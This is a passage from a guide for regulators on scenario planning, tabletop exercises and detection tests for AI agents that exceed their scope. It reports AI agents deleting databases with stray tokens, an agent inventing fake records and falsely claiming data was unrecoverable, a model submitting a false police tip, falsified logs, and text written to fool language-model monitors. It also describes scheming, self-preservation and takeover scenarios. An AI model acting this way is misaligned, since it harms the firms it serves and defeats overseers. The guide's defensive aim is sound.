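To use the template, regulators need a failure to apply it to, and past incidents won't include every one worth planning for. Regulators can look further ahead by crossing two uncertain forces, as in the DRCF's four futures for agents. The DRCF took those futures from one of its members, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

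For *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, ICO staff listed technical forces, such as the cost of computing power and the supply of training data, and social ones, such as investment, fear of being left behind and the hope of saving on staff. They chose capability and adoption because each could plausibly turn out high or low over the following two to five years, and either would greatly change the regulator's work.

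For each future, the ICO described what it would expect to see, including in its own caseload. If agents are scarce and simple, it gets a manageable number of complaints about poor uses. If they are "just good enough to be everywhere", errors are constant, complaints become routine and correcting the agent is part of everyone's job. If agents are capable but rare, investigations are few and complex, and no two are alike. If they are capable and everywhere, much of the harm comes from agents that work as intended, and mistakes are hard to find among so much activity. A regulator's own caseload can therefore give it some idea of which future is arriving. In *AI'll get that* (2026), a press notice from January, the ICO promises to monitor developments throughout the year.

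The grid, though, combines autonomy, reliability, alignment and several other qualities under "capability", and the ICO acknowledges that they may not rise together. Its high-capability futures also assume some progress in controlling agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very capable but poorly controlled, so no corner of the grid describes them well. A supervisor who reuses the grid could replace capability with how reliably agents stay within their scope.

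A health regulator might draw a grid with the share of hospitals that let agents buy supplies on one axis and the number of different models those agents run on along the other. In the corner where most hospitals let agents buy supplies and nearly all rely on one model, a price announcement on a Friday evening prompts agents at forty hospitals to buy gloves at once, and the supplier runs out. The regulator can then use the template to work through that event. The method suits decisions about powers, data and staff, and it need not take long. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a one-day exercise that CIGI ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

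### Severe but plausible cases

For regular tests of firms, supervisors mostly want a scenario severe enough to strain a firm's plan but credible enough that the plan should cope. The easiest way to write one is to combine events that have each happened somewhere into a new sequence. Suppose a housing association's agent finds a stray access token and deletes the tenancy records, as happened with PocketOS's data. In this scenario, though, the deletion happens the day before rents are due, and the hosting provider keeps no backups of its own. If a firm objects that the scenario is far-fetched, the writer can ask which part it doubts and point to the precedent.

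The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group maintains a shared library of such cases for the UK's financial sector. The Bank of England co-chairs the group, whose members come from industry and the authorities. Two of the library's scenarios concern AI. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from a deputy governor of the Bank to Parliament's Treasury Committee, describes them as severe but plausible cyber cases in which attackers use new AI technologies. A bank that has rehearsed both has practised defending itself against somebody else's AI, but it may never have discussed what to do if its own agent starts moving money without having been attacked.

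That gap may close. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank is working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Until then, a supervisor who needs a case about an agent exceeding its scope will probably have to write one.

### Working backwards from the damage

Unlike those two methods, which start with causes and trace their effects, reverse stress testing starts with an outcome the firm could not tolerate and works back to what would have to go wrong to produce it. UK banks have had to run such tests since the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

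Reverse stress testing starts with a bad outcome, such as a pension administrator failing to pay 40,000 pensioners on the first of the month, and works back to possible causes. One cause might be a payment file full of wrong account numbers. An agent that tidies up duplicate records could produce such a file if it can edit bank details. The administrator compares the total it is about to pay with the total it owes, but this check would miss the error because the agent changed where the money goes, not how much is paid. The exercise therefore reveals the need to check every altered account, without relying on a past incident. Reverse stress testing is the best choice when a firm insists that something cannot happen, or when there are few recorded incidents, as with runaway tool use. Its weakness is that people tend to stop at the first route they find, so the organiser should ask for two more.

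Backcasting also starts from a crisis, but it works backwards to decisions that somebody is making or neglecting now. Suppose that in March 2028 a care regulator has to tell several hundred homes to switch off the agents that order their residents' medicines, but can't because it doesn't know which homes have them. In 2027, homes had adopted the agents quickly and let their manual ordering lapse. In 2026, the regulator had redesigned its annual return and left out a question about agents. Adding that question today would take almost no effort. Backcasting is most useful to an authority planning its own next two or three years. It is less useful for testing a firm, which has little control over a regulator's forms.

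### Apollo Research's twelve scenarios

Scenario writers can also collect existing scenarios. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 academic, think-tank and government works on the future of AI. They kept 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They then dropped those whose outcomes were too vague to price, which left 12. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The others involve war, economic disruption, a cyber incident and the manipulation of people.

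The study sorts the twelve by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both and converted it to a score with the formula 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion). The $31 that Operator spent on eggs scores 10, and extinction scores nearly 100.

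However, they used the same cost estimate for both dimensions, so each scenario scores the same on both and the second dimension adds no information. This matters to a regulator because a £60,000 purchase that ends by itself needs a different plan from one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure. Some of their estimates are also rough, and the lowest is $3 billion in their table but $30 billion in a footnote.

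Stix and colleagues derive three degrees of loss of control from the scores. A "deviation" is anything that costs less than about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that threshold but can be contained at great cost, while "strict" loss of control means an outcome such as extinction. They class both the egg purchase and Replit's deleted database as deviations, and the hospital's gloves would also count as one. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, argues that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses. All twelve scenarios exceed the threshold, so they may suit a national emergency planner, but they include none of the deviations on which a supervisor of firms will spend nearly all of its time.

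### Signs that a scenario is becoming real

A scenario is more useful if the authority also knows what to watch for. During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces, and then looked for evidence of them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the same method to AI. An "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The report proposes seven indicators, drawing on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, expert interviews and two tabletop exercises.

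The list is for policymakers, AI companies and researchers. A regulator is outside the firm and usually two steps removed from the model's developer, so it can observe some of the list's seven items much better than others.

| Indicator | Meaning | What a regulator could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply | Very little. The signs are gaps and invented reasons in the model's written reasoning, which firms and developers hold. |
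| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Complaints, if the people affected realise what happened. |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Mismatches between what an agent reported and an outside record, such as a bank statement. |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Whether the agent stops when the firm switches it off in a supervised test. |
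| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond its limits | Unusual permission requests and network connections, if the firm logs and reports them. |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the right one only in training | Good headline figures alongside bad results for some groups. |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual decline in how well the system keeps to its intended behaviour | Changes in the answers when the firm repeats the same tests every quarter. |

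Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list detection signs for five of the seven, but none for manipulation or self-preservation. The entries for those two in the last column are suggestions for supervisors that go beyond their report, as are the outside records and repeated tests.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the risk to start with, because a firm can count it. The hospital could report each month how many times its agent used or requested access that was not on its approved list. At PocketOS, such a log might have shown the agent picking up the stray token, but there were only nine seconds to act, so the log would have been more useful for protecting the next firm. Goal misgeneralisation is also easier to detect than it sounds. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes humanitarian aid, improves its delivery times and neglects people who are hard to reach.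 A regulator could find that by comparing results by district, without access to the model.

Scheming is the hardest behavior to write into a scenario because the word describes a motive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the Replit case, where the agent created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database. An investigator can confirm both actions but can only infer that the agent took them to avoid correction, so supervisors should use their forms to ask what the agent did.

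The Replit deletion also shows how hard it is to apply the report's warning levels, which run from 0 (no signs anywhere) to 5 (controls have failed and harm is widespread). Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The signs of level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The deletion was isolated, but the report finds three indicators in it, so it could be placed at either level. The report takes no position on the current level. An authority would do better to tie each response to a number of reports, for example by asking every hospital to check its logins once three have reported the same fault.

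### Scenarios that fail to prepare anyone

Scenarios based on a well-publicised incident are more useful if they keep its mechanism but change the boundary the agent crosses. In the PocketOS incident, an agent found a credential with more power than its task required. With a different token, the agent might email every customer or cancel their bookings. Planners tend to retell the incident with only the names changed. PocketOS's hosting provider now delays deletions, so an exact repeat there would probably fail, and a firm that has rehearsed it may conclude that it is safe.

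A scenario with a single cause is misleading, because participants fix that cause and consider the problem solved. A good scenario has at least one contributing fault that remains after the first fix. The PocketOS deletion involved a failed login, a stray token with far too many permissions, and backups stored alongside the live data. Had any one of these been different, the firm would have lost much less or nothing. Stix and colleagues found that the great majority of the scenarios they reviewed had several mechanisms, often cascading, and grouped the scenarios by outcome because they could not separate the causes consistently.

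Extreme scenarios also fail because they give the people in the room no decision to make. One of the twelve in the Apollo set concerns a security system that operates across the whole US economy. It treats human delay as a risk, locks out administrators and resists removal from firmware and backups, until hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $13.3 trillion by estimating what two hurricanes would have cost if they had struck the entire country. A hospital's head of IT can't do anything with a scenario on that scale, but she can work with one in which a security agent locks out her two administrators at 9 p.m. on a Friday because one of them logged in from an unfamiliar address. The mechanism is the same, but she has to decide whether to cut the agent's access while it is also blocking a real intruder.

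Before an authority drops a scenario because it looks unlikely, it should check whether something else could cause the same damage. Climate modellers have faced a similar choice, since their newest framework gives less prominence to the very high-emissions pathways on which many severe stress tests rely. Young argues in *CMIP7 and the future of climate scenarios* that a less plausible emissions pathway does not automatically mean less severe physical risk. Similarly, a developer may repair the flaw that let an agent ignore a stop command, but a firm could still be unable to stop an agent for some other reason, such as the only person with the password being on a flight.

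How plausible a scenario needs to be depends on its purpose. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios chosen partly to provoke thought, which is reasonable for a discussion of long-term policy. But a supervisor who intends to criticise a firm for failing a test needs a scenario plausible enough for the firm to accept as fair.

### Whether to attach probabilities

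An authority has limited time, and a likely failure deserves more of it than an equally harmful but unlikely one. Without numbers, people still judge likelihood, but only implicitly. Two supervisors who both call an event "unlikely" may mean 1% and 30%, and they won't discover the difference until they write the figures down. The authority can also compare written estimates with what happens, and so learn whose judgment to trust next time.

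The usual objection to giving scenarios likelihoods is that nobody has the data to estimate a failure rate. Firms also replace the underlying models every few months, so even a good estimate would soon be out of date. Stix and colleagues decline to give likelihoods for any of their scenarios.

Each field the writer fills in makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to occur exactly as told. If the hospital scenario depends on five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. Participants who see "3%" on the first page may take the risk less seriously, although the chance that some agent at some hospital will overspend could be far higher. Any probability should therefore apply to a class of events, such as an agent spending more than £50,000 without authority at any supervised hospital within a year.

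Probability estimates are less useful when the potential harm is very large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel governments to treat loss of control as a security priority. The 5% is hypothetical, and their argument barely depends on it. Stix and colleagues value the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion, so a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of about $27 trillion. A chance one hundred times smaller still gives $272 billion, which is more than any regulator's budget. If nearly any probability leads to the same conclusion, estimating it doesn't help anyone choose between two scenarios.

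For ordinary failures, a committee can use probability without estimating it. Suppose a daily cap on the hospital's login would cost £2,000 a year in staff time and would prevent the £60,000 purchase. The cap pays for itself if the chance of such a purchase is more than 2,000 ÷ 60,000, or one in 30 (about 3%) a year. Committee members who disagree over whether the true figure is 5% or 20% can still agree that it is above one in 30.

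That calculation belongs in the authority's file on which controls to recommend. The participants' papers should not include probabilities, because participants are responding to an event that has already begun. The authority can ask its own experts to estimate a probability range for each class of failure, separately and before they confer, and then compare their estimates with what firms report over the following two years.

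## Choosing and running the exercise

The hospital's glove scenario now has an agent, a login, a rate of spending and a list of facts to withhold. It still needs participants, a clock and someone to record what they do. American emergency planners usually follow the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a Federal Emergency Management Agency manual that covers emergencies from hurricanes to chemical spills. NIST has an older guide for computer systems, Special Publication 800-84 (2006). The steps are much the same in both: fix the objectives, pick a format, assign roles, script the events, appoint observers, run the session and hold a debrief. Both manuals predate today's AI agents, which matters mostly for timing, because an agent can finish its work before the participants have agreed who is in charge.

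### Two or three objectives

HSEEP planners write objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Test our readiness for AI incidents" meets almost none of these criteria. For the hospital, a usable objective that an observer could check with a watch would be that someone with the authority to suspend the agent's login does so within 15 minutes of the supplier's email.

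Two or three objectives are enough because time is short. *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide to one-hour exercises from Australia's government-run National AI Centre, allots 30 minutes to new developments and the discussion of them. With three objectives, each would get ten minutes, but six would leave only five minutes each, which is barely enough to find out who may make the decision.

The questions supervisors already ask firms are a good basis for an exercise. US bank regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can answer these questions on paper, but an exercise makes it demonstrate the answers. To test the audit question, the organiser picks one recent payment made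 by an agent and gives the bank an hour to show which instruction led to it and who approved it.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, lists nine topics that a response policy should address. Some can serve directly as objectives for the exercise, such as when to keep watching a misbehaving system and when to step in, or how to preserve the affected system and its data as evidence. Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, setting out what to do with the system during the weeks it can take to find out why it failed. The organisers could ask the hospital for its plan at the start of the session and, if it has none, record that as the first finding.

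### Discussion or live test

HSEEP separates exercises in which people talk, such as tabletop exercises, from those in which they act. The smallest exercise of the second type is a drill, which tests a single function, such as revoking a login. In a functional exercise, staff respond in real time to simulated events, and a full-scale exercise also involves moving real people and equipment.

A discussion works better when nobody is sure who decides. It takes an afternoon at most, senior people will come, and nothing can break. A drill suits a narrow factual question, such as how many orders still go out after someone suspends the login. An authority should normally hold the discussion first, because a drill of the stop button is wasted if the head of supplies and the IT department disagree over who may press it. The authority can then drill the one or two actions that everyone in the discussion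 relied on.

A live test can use a short script instead of a misbehaving agent. A script that submits a dummy order every 20 seconds in a test copy of the purchasing system produces the same flood and is much easier to control. Some testers will want a real agent anyway. The US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends both drills and simulations of control incidents, but advises testers to set AI systems against a firm's controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, but they were connected to the internet, so someone who did not build the test environment should check that it is sealed off.

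### Announced or unannounced

Advance notice helps busy people attend and avoids accidents, but it also makes the results look better than they should, because some participants will read the plan the night before. Under the Australian guide's compromise, participants know the date and do some general reading, but first see the scenario on the day. That is good enough for most discussions, but not for testing whether anyone notices the agent, since people who know an exercise is under way will check every mailbox.

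Unannounced tests need more safeguards. Staff who think the orders are real may call the police or freeze a genuine account. At least two people at the hospital should know about the test, in case one is away, and one of them must be senior enough to end it. The organisers also need a code word that stops the test immediately. If the supplier's staff will receive messages, the supplier must agree to this first. A regulator would normally agree a window of several weeks with the chief executive and leave everyone else uninformed.

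### Other authorities and firms

An authority that runs an exercise alone can arrange it quickly and be frank about its own weaknesses, but it will miss problems in handovers to other authorities. Suppose the health regulator learns at 9 p.m. that a second hospital has the same fault, and somebody says "we'd call the cyber agency". In a solo exercise the discussion moves on. If the agency's duty officer is in the room, she may reply that nobody broke in and that her agency doesn't take such calls. It makes sense to hold one session alone, to fix the obvious gaps, and then one with the two or three authorities whose help participants relied on in the first. Before the joint session, lawyers should settle whether the authorities may share a firm's records. Exercises for a whole financial system take much more work to organise. The G7's finance ministries have agreed to hold some on AI-driven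 cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*.

The case for inviting firms is that they hold the logs and control the agents. They may also use terms differently from regulators. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that his agency's 2024 exercise was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to the field. The drawback is that a firm that fears enforcement will send its lawyers and recite its policy, and it will say even less if its competitors are in the room.

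To ease firms' fear of enforcement, the regulator could promise in writing not to penalise a firm for a weakness it reveals in the exercise, provided that the firm repairs it by an agreed date and no customer is already suffering harm. If the regulator's lawyers won't accept that, officials can play the firm themselves, with an engineer from outside the sector to check that their account of what the systems would do is realistic. Officials will learn more about the regulator than about any hospital from this version.

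### Casting the roles

HSEEP distinguishes the players, who make the decisions, from the staff who run the exercise. A facilitator leads the discussion. In larger exercises, controllers release information and simulators play absent parties, such as the supplier's credit desk or a journalist. Evaluators watch and take notes but do not join in.

Players should be the people who would make the decisions when the scenario takes place. For a Friday evening, this means the manager on duty rather than the head of department. Group size depends on the purpose of the exercise. The National AI Centre recommends three to five people, including the facilitator, which suits one team in one organisation. A dozen people can represent several organisations and still hold a single conversation.

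The Australian guide says that the facilitator needs neither seniority nor expertise and should steer people away from technical detail. That works for the guide's scenarios, which are about accountability, but less well for scenarios about agents, where the whole event may depend on what a login permits. An engineer should sit beside the facilitator and answer technical questions in a sentence or two.

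### Writing the timeline

An inject is new information that the organisers give participants at a set point in the exercise. The script lists each inject's time, recipient and content, and the decision it should prompt. The table fits the glove scenario into the Australian one-hour timetable.

| Minute in the room | Time in the scenario | Inject | Decision it should prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before 6 p.m. | A briefing on the hospital and its purchasing agent | None |
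| 10 | 6.20 p.m. | The supplier's credit desk emails a shared mailbox: 60 orders so far, worth £30,000 | Who reads the mailbox, and may that person suspend the agent? |
| 20 | 6.30 p.m. | If nobody has acted, the total is now 90 orders and £45,000 | Suspend now, or wait for IT? |
| 30 | 6.45 p.m. | The stock system has cancelled the standing order with another supplier | Cancel the agent's orders, or keep some? |
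| 40 | 9 p.m. | A second hospital reports similar orders | Does the regulator warn the others tonight? |
| 50 | None | The scenario ends and the debrief starts | What needs fixing, and who will fix it? |

The first discussion runs in real time. While the players talk for ten minutes, the agent places another 30 orders and spends another £15,000. The facilitator should keep the total on a screen everybody can see. Later injects can skip ahead, because little happens between 6.45 and 9.00.

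Every script also needs a plan for when a player does the right thing immediately. If the duty manager suspends the login at minute 11, the 6.30 inject no longer makes sense. The organisers could have a replacement ready in which IT reports that the agent has a second login with the same supplier. They shouldn't invent obstacles just to keep to the script, because players soon notice and stop trying. If the objective was a suspension within 15 minutes, the hospital has met it, and the organisers can use the spare time for the regulator's decision.

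The timeline does not include the withheld facts. The engineer and whoever plays the supplier have them and share them only if players ask.

### Observing, running and debriefing

Each objective needs an evaluator who is not the facilitator, because nobody can lead a discussion and time it accurately at the same time. Evaluators should record actions with times, such as "6.27, duty manager says she needs IT's permission", and leave their opinions for later. They should preferably come from another department or authority, because it is awkward to record that your own director did not know who could stop the agent.

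The facilitator opens by saying that the purpose is to find faults in systems, not in people. During the session, the most useful thing the facilitator can do is ask for specifics. If a player says "we would check the policy", the National AI Centre suggests asking which policy, who owns it and where the organisation recorded it. In exercises with live messages, every email and call should begin with the word "exercise", except in an unannounced test.

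The debrief starts before anyone leaves, while people still remember why they hesitated. Players speak first and evaluators second, so the evaluators' account doesn't shape what players recall. The Australian guide suggests no more than three priority issues and one to three actions the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months. These go into the after-action report, the written record of the exercise.

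### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The most fully documented exercise about AI agents acting on their own is a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior US officials that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

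In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. An expert briefs the players, who discuss their aims and options and recommend a course to the president. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and have since spread through computer systems worldwide, taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players advise the president again and review their first recommendations.

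The most useful finding, from the first turn, was that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and that the possible responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted military moves to prevent action against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. Players in all four runs asked for a faster way to identify the source.

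They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Regulators can use the same approach. At the hospital, suspending the login, saving the logs and asking the supplier to hold the shipment all make sense whether the cause was hidden text on a web page or the agent's own choice. Players should have to name such steps before anyone argues about the cause.

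Shutdown was the other recurring problem. Players in every run doubted that the government could switch off vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they wanted to know which ones to disconnect first. With no list for this, they used the government's general list of critical sectors. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the equipment. In one of the four runs, players noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks too, so the people coordinating the response might be unable to reach one another, which is a weakness of any plan that depends on phone calls.

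The mix of players and the method of analysis limit what the results can support. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, while the third run had one among its 12 players. Agreement across all four runs is therefore partly agreement among people who study the subject for a living. RAND analysts also decided afterwards, from the notes, which issues had mattered most.

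Smith and colleagues also drew their players only from government, universities and research organisations. The players concluded that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks and expertise from AI laboratories, but nobody from either group was there to say how quickly a company could answer, or whether it would. By the second turn the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues plan further runs with more carefully developed options.

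### CISA's exercises of 2024

By contrast, the published participant list for CISA's four-hour exercise in June 2024 includes no bank, hospital or sector regulator. It names 13 technology companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and three other parts of the federal government. More than 50 experts met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and worked through how they would share information and respond together after a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

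A second exercise filled part of that gap. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it included critical infrastructure operators who were adding AI to their own systems, and participants tested a draft guide to working together. The finished guide, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, came out in January 2025. It describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA says about 150 specialists from the two exercises helped shape it.

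Few exercises lead so visibly to a product, and testing the draft on the people who would use it was a good idea. Less is public about what went wrong during the exercise. CISA's announcement of the first exercise includes approving quotations from ten of the companies that took part, but none of the faults that the exercise exposed. An authority that wants other firms to learn from its exercises should publish the faults, without names if necessary.

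### Two one-hour exercises

The National AI Centre offers three scenarios, all for ordinary organisations. In one, a customer-service chatbot starts giving misleading information. In another, a recruitment tool prompts concerns about discrimination, and in the third, a grant application drafted with AI contains inaccurate citations and claims. Each is about who was accountable and who should have checked. None of the systems takes an action that someone must stop within minutes, so a firm could do well in all three scenarios without finding out whether it can suspend an agent.

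In-Q-Tel's role-play is about a tool that detects faked videos. Officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences when a data scientist discovers that the tool is biased, and the players have to decide what to do. In-Q-Tel deliberately chose an accidental fault. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents are too old to include many agents, but they are a reason to doubt a programme that rehearses only attacks.

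| Exercise | Who decided | What it tested | What it left out | Attack, or agent acting uninstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | Officials and analysts playing a White House committee | Advice to the president, first without knowing the cause | Companies, and any practical test of shutdown | Uninstructed agents, revealed halfway through |
| CISA, June 2024 | AI companies and federal agencies | Sharing information and responding together | Sector regulators and firms that merely use AI | Cyber incident involving an AI system |
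| National AI Centre | A small team in one organisation | Accountability, checking and disclosure | Time pressure from a fast-acting agent, and other organisations | Neither: faulty output and poor oversight |
| In-Q-Tel | Players in a one-hour role-play | What to do about a faulty tool at a critical moment | Actions by the AI system itself | Neither: a biased tool |

Only RAND's scenario includes agents that act without instructions, and its players advised a president rather than supervising a firm. A regulator will therefore have to build its own exercise from parts of existing ones. RAND's method of withholding the cause from players is worth copying, and CISA showed that AI developers will take part if a government agency invites them.

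### Whether exercises improve performance

Exercises clearly reveal faults, but it is harder to establish whether organisations that hold them handle later emergencies better. Advocates mostly argue from experience. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans alone are not enough. This may well be true, but the article is an opinion piece rather than a study.

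Researchers in emergency medicine have tried to measure the effect. *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for disasters, most of them about live drills. The drills seemed to familiarise staff with procedures and expose problems in areas such as communications and patient flow. However, most of the studies had serious design flaws, and there was too little evidence on other methods, including tabletop exercises, to recommend any. Research on public health exercises often relies on participants' own ratings at the end of the session, which can rise because people enjoyed the day or feel more confident, even if they wouldn't respond any faster.

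Debriefs have better evidence behind them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67). With an effect of that size, the average performer after a debrief does better than about three quarters of those who had none. Many of the underlying studies tested people soon afterwards on a similar task, whereas a hospital may go years before an AI agent next acts beyond its scope. The finding is still a good reason to keep the debrief at full length when a session overruns.

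The evidence for scenario planning is thinner still. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which management students who used the method were less swayed by how a problem was worded. Students working on a case for an hour or two are in a very different position from officials whose plan has to last until the next emergency.

In future runs of RAND's exercise, Smith and colleagues may give players the ability to trace an attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see whether it helps them respond. Comparing capabilities this way could provide better evidence, although it would only show how they perform in a game, not in a real event.

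Regulators are well placed to test whether an exercise speeds up firms' responses, because they supervise many similar firms and can't exercise with all of them at once. Suppose a health regulator oversees 40 hospitals that use AI purchasing agents. It picks 20 at random for a tabletop exercise this spring and leaves the other 20 until the autumn. In the summer, it runs the same unannounced drill at all 40 and records how many minutes pass before somebody suspends the agent's login. The regulator can then see whether the first 20 were faster, and every hospital still gets the exercise.

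If exercises had an effect as large as the one Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found for debriefs, a trial with forty hospitals would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the regulator would need roughly 70 hospitals. Two or three authorities could reach that number by running the same drill and pooling their results.

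## Testing detection: would anyone notice, and how soon

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can suspend an agent. In the glove scenario, the organisers alert the hospital with an email from the supplier's credit desk at 6.20 p.m. A detection test leaves out the email and measures how long the hospital takes to find the orders on its own. To design one, an authority needs to know where the orders would show up and who could see them there.

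### Six places to look

An agent's action can leave traces in six places. The table shows what each would contain after the Friday-evening orders, assuming the hospital rents its agent from a software company, which runs it on a cloud provider's machines.

| Place | What it would show | Who usually holds it | How a health regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output and reasoning | A written plan to buy before prices rise at midnight | The software company or the model's developer | Through the hospital, if its contract entitles it to a copy |
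| Harness | Each request to submit an order, with time and amount | The software company | Through the hospital, on the same condition |
| Host machine | The programs that ran and the files they opened | The cloud provider and the software company | With difficulty, because the hospital isn't the cloud provider's customer |
| Network | A connection to the supplier every 20 seconds, usually without its contents | The cloud provider and the software company | With the same difficulty |
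| Identity and credential logs | Which login the agent used, when, and with what permissions | The hospital for its own systems, the supplier for its website | From the hospital, or by asking the supplier |
| Records of the system acted upon | 120 orders of £500 | The supplier | The hospital can download its own order history |

The agent's written reasoning may help explain why it bought the gloves, but the supplier's records are better evidence that it did, because the agent didn't write them. The security executive in TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. But all 120 orders look valid in the supplier's records, so somebody has to compare them with the hospital's policy, which bars the agent from buying.

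Regulators can usually require records from the firms they supervise, but often not from those firms' suppliers. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents wanted contracts to fill this gap with audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence, ExecutiveGov reports. A request alone may not produce the records. In August 2026 a member of the US Congress asked Anthropic for the logs of its July incidents, and the company replied without them, according to Casar's follow-up letter (2026). A supervisor should therefore check the hospital's contract with the software company before the exercise and, during it, ask the hospital to produce one record that the company holds.

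### What the October guidance recommends

Practices 3 and 4 of the October 2026 US guidance cover detection. According to the National Law Review commentary, an operator following them defines each agent's boundary and scope of action, then monitors the model, harness, host and network. The operator also keeps the monitoring and logs out of the agent's reach, places canaries, and tests the monitors by attacking them.

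The boundary comes first because a monitor needs something to compare an action with. In July 2026 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A monitor that checked only for those actions could have let the tip through. For the glove agent, a short list of permitted actions (search, read prices, write a comparison) is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, because any action that nobody thought of then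 counts as outside the boundary.

Investigators found falsified records after the Hugging Face attack. Keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them guards against this. At the hospital, the harness could copy every request to storage that the agent's logins cannot open.

A canary is a decoy that reveals when an agent has gone outside its bounds. The hospital could leave a fake supplier password in a folder that the purchasing agent has no reason to open, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Since nobody has a legitimate use for the password, nearly every alarm deserves attention. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, so decoys in files like that might have caught it. They would not have caught the glove agent, because it placed its orders with the login the hospital had given it.

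Monitors need testing because many are language models that read what the agent writes. The guidance warns that this text may contain material aimed at the monitor. An agent might write "the finance team has approved this order", and the monitor might accept this as true. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that people and AI systems should test the monitors by attacking them, and that operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering.

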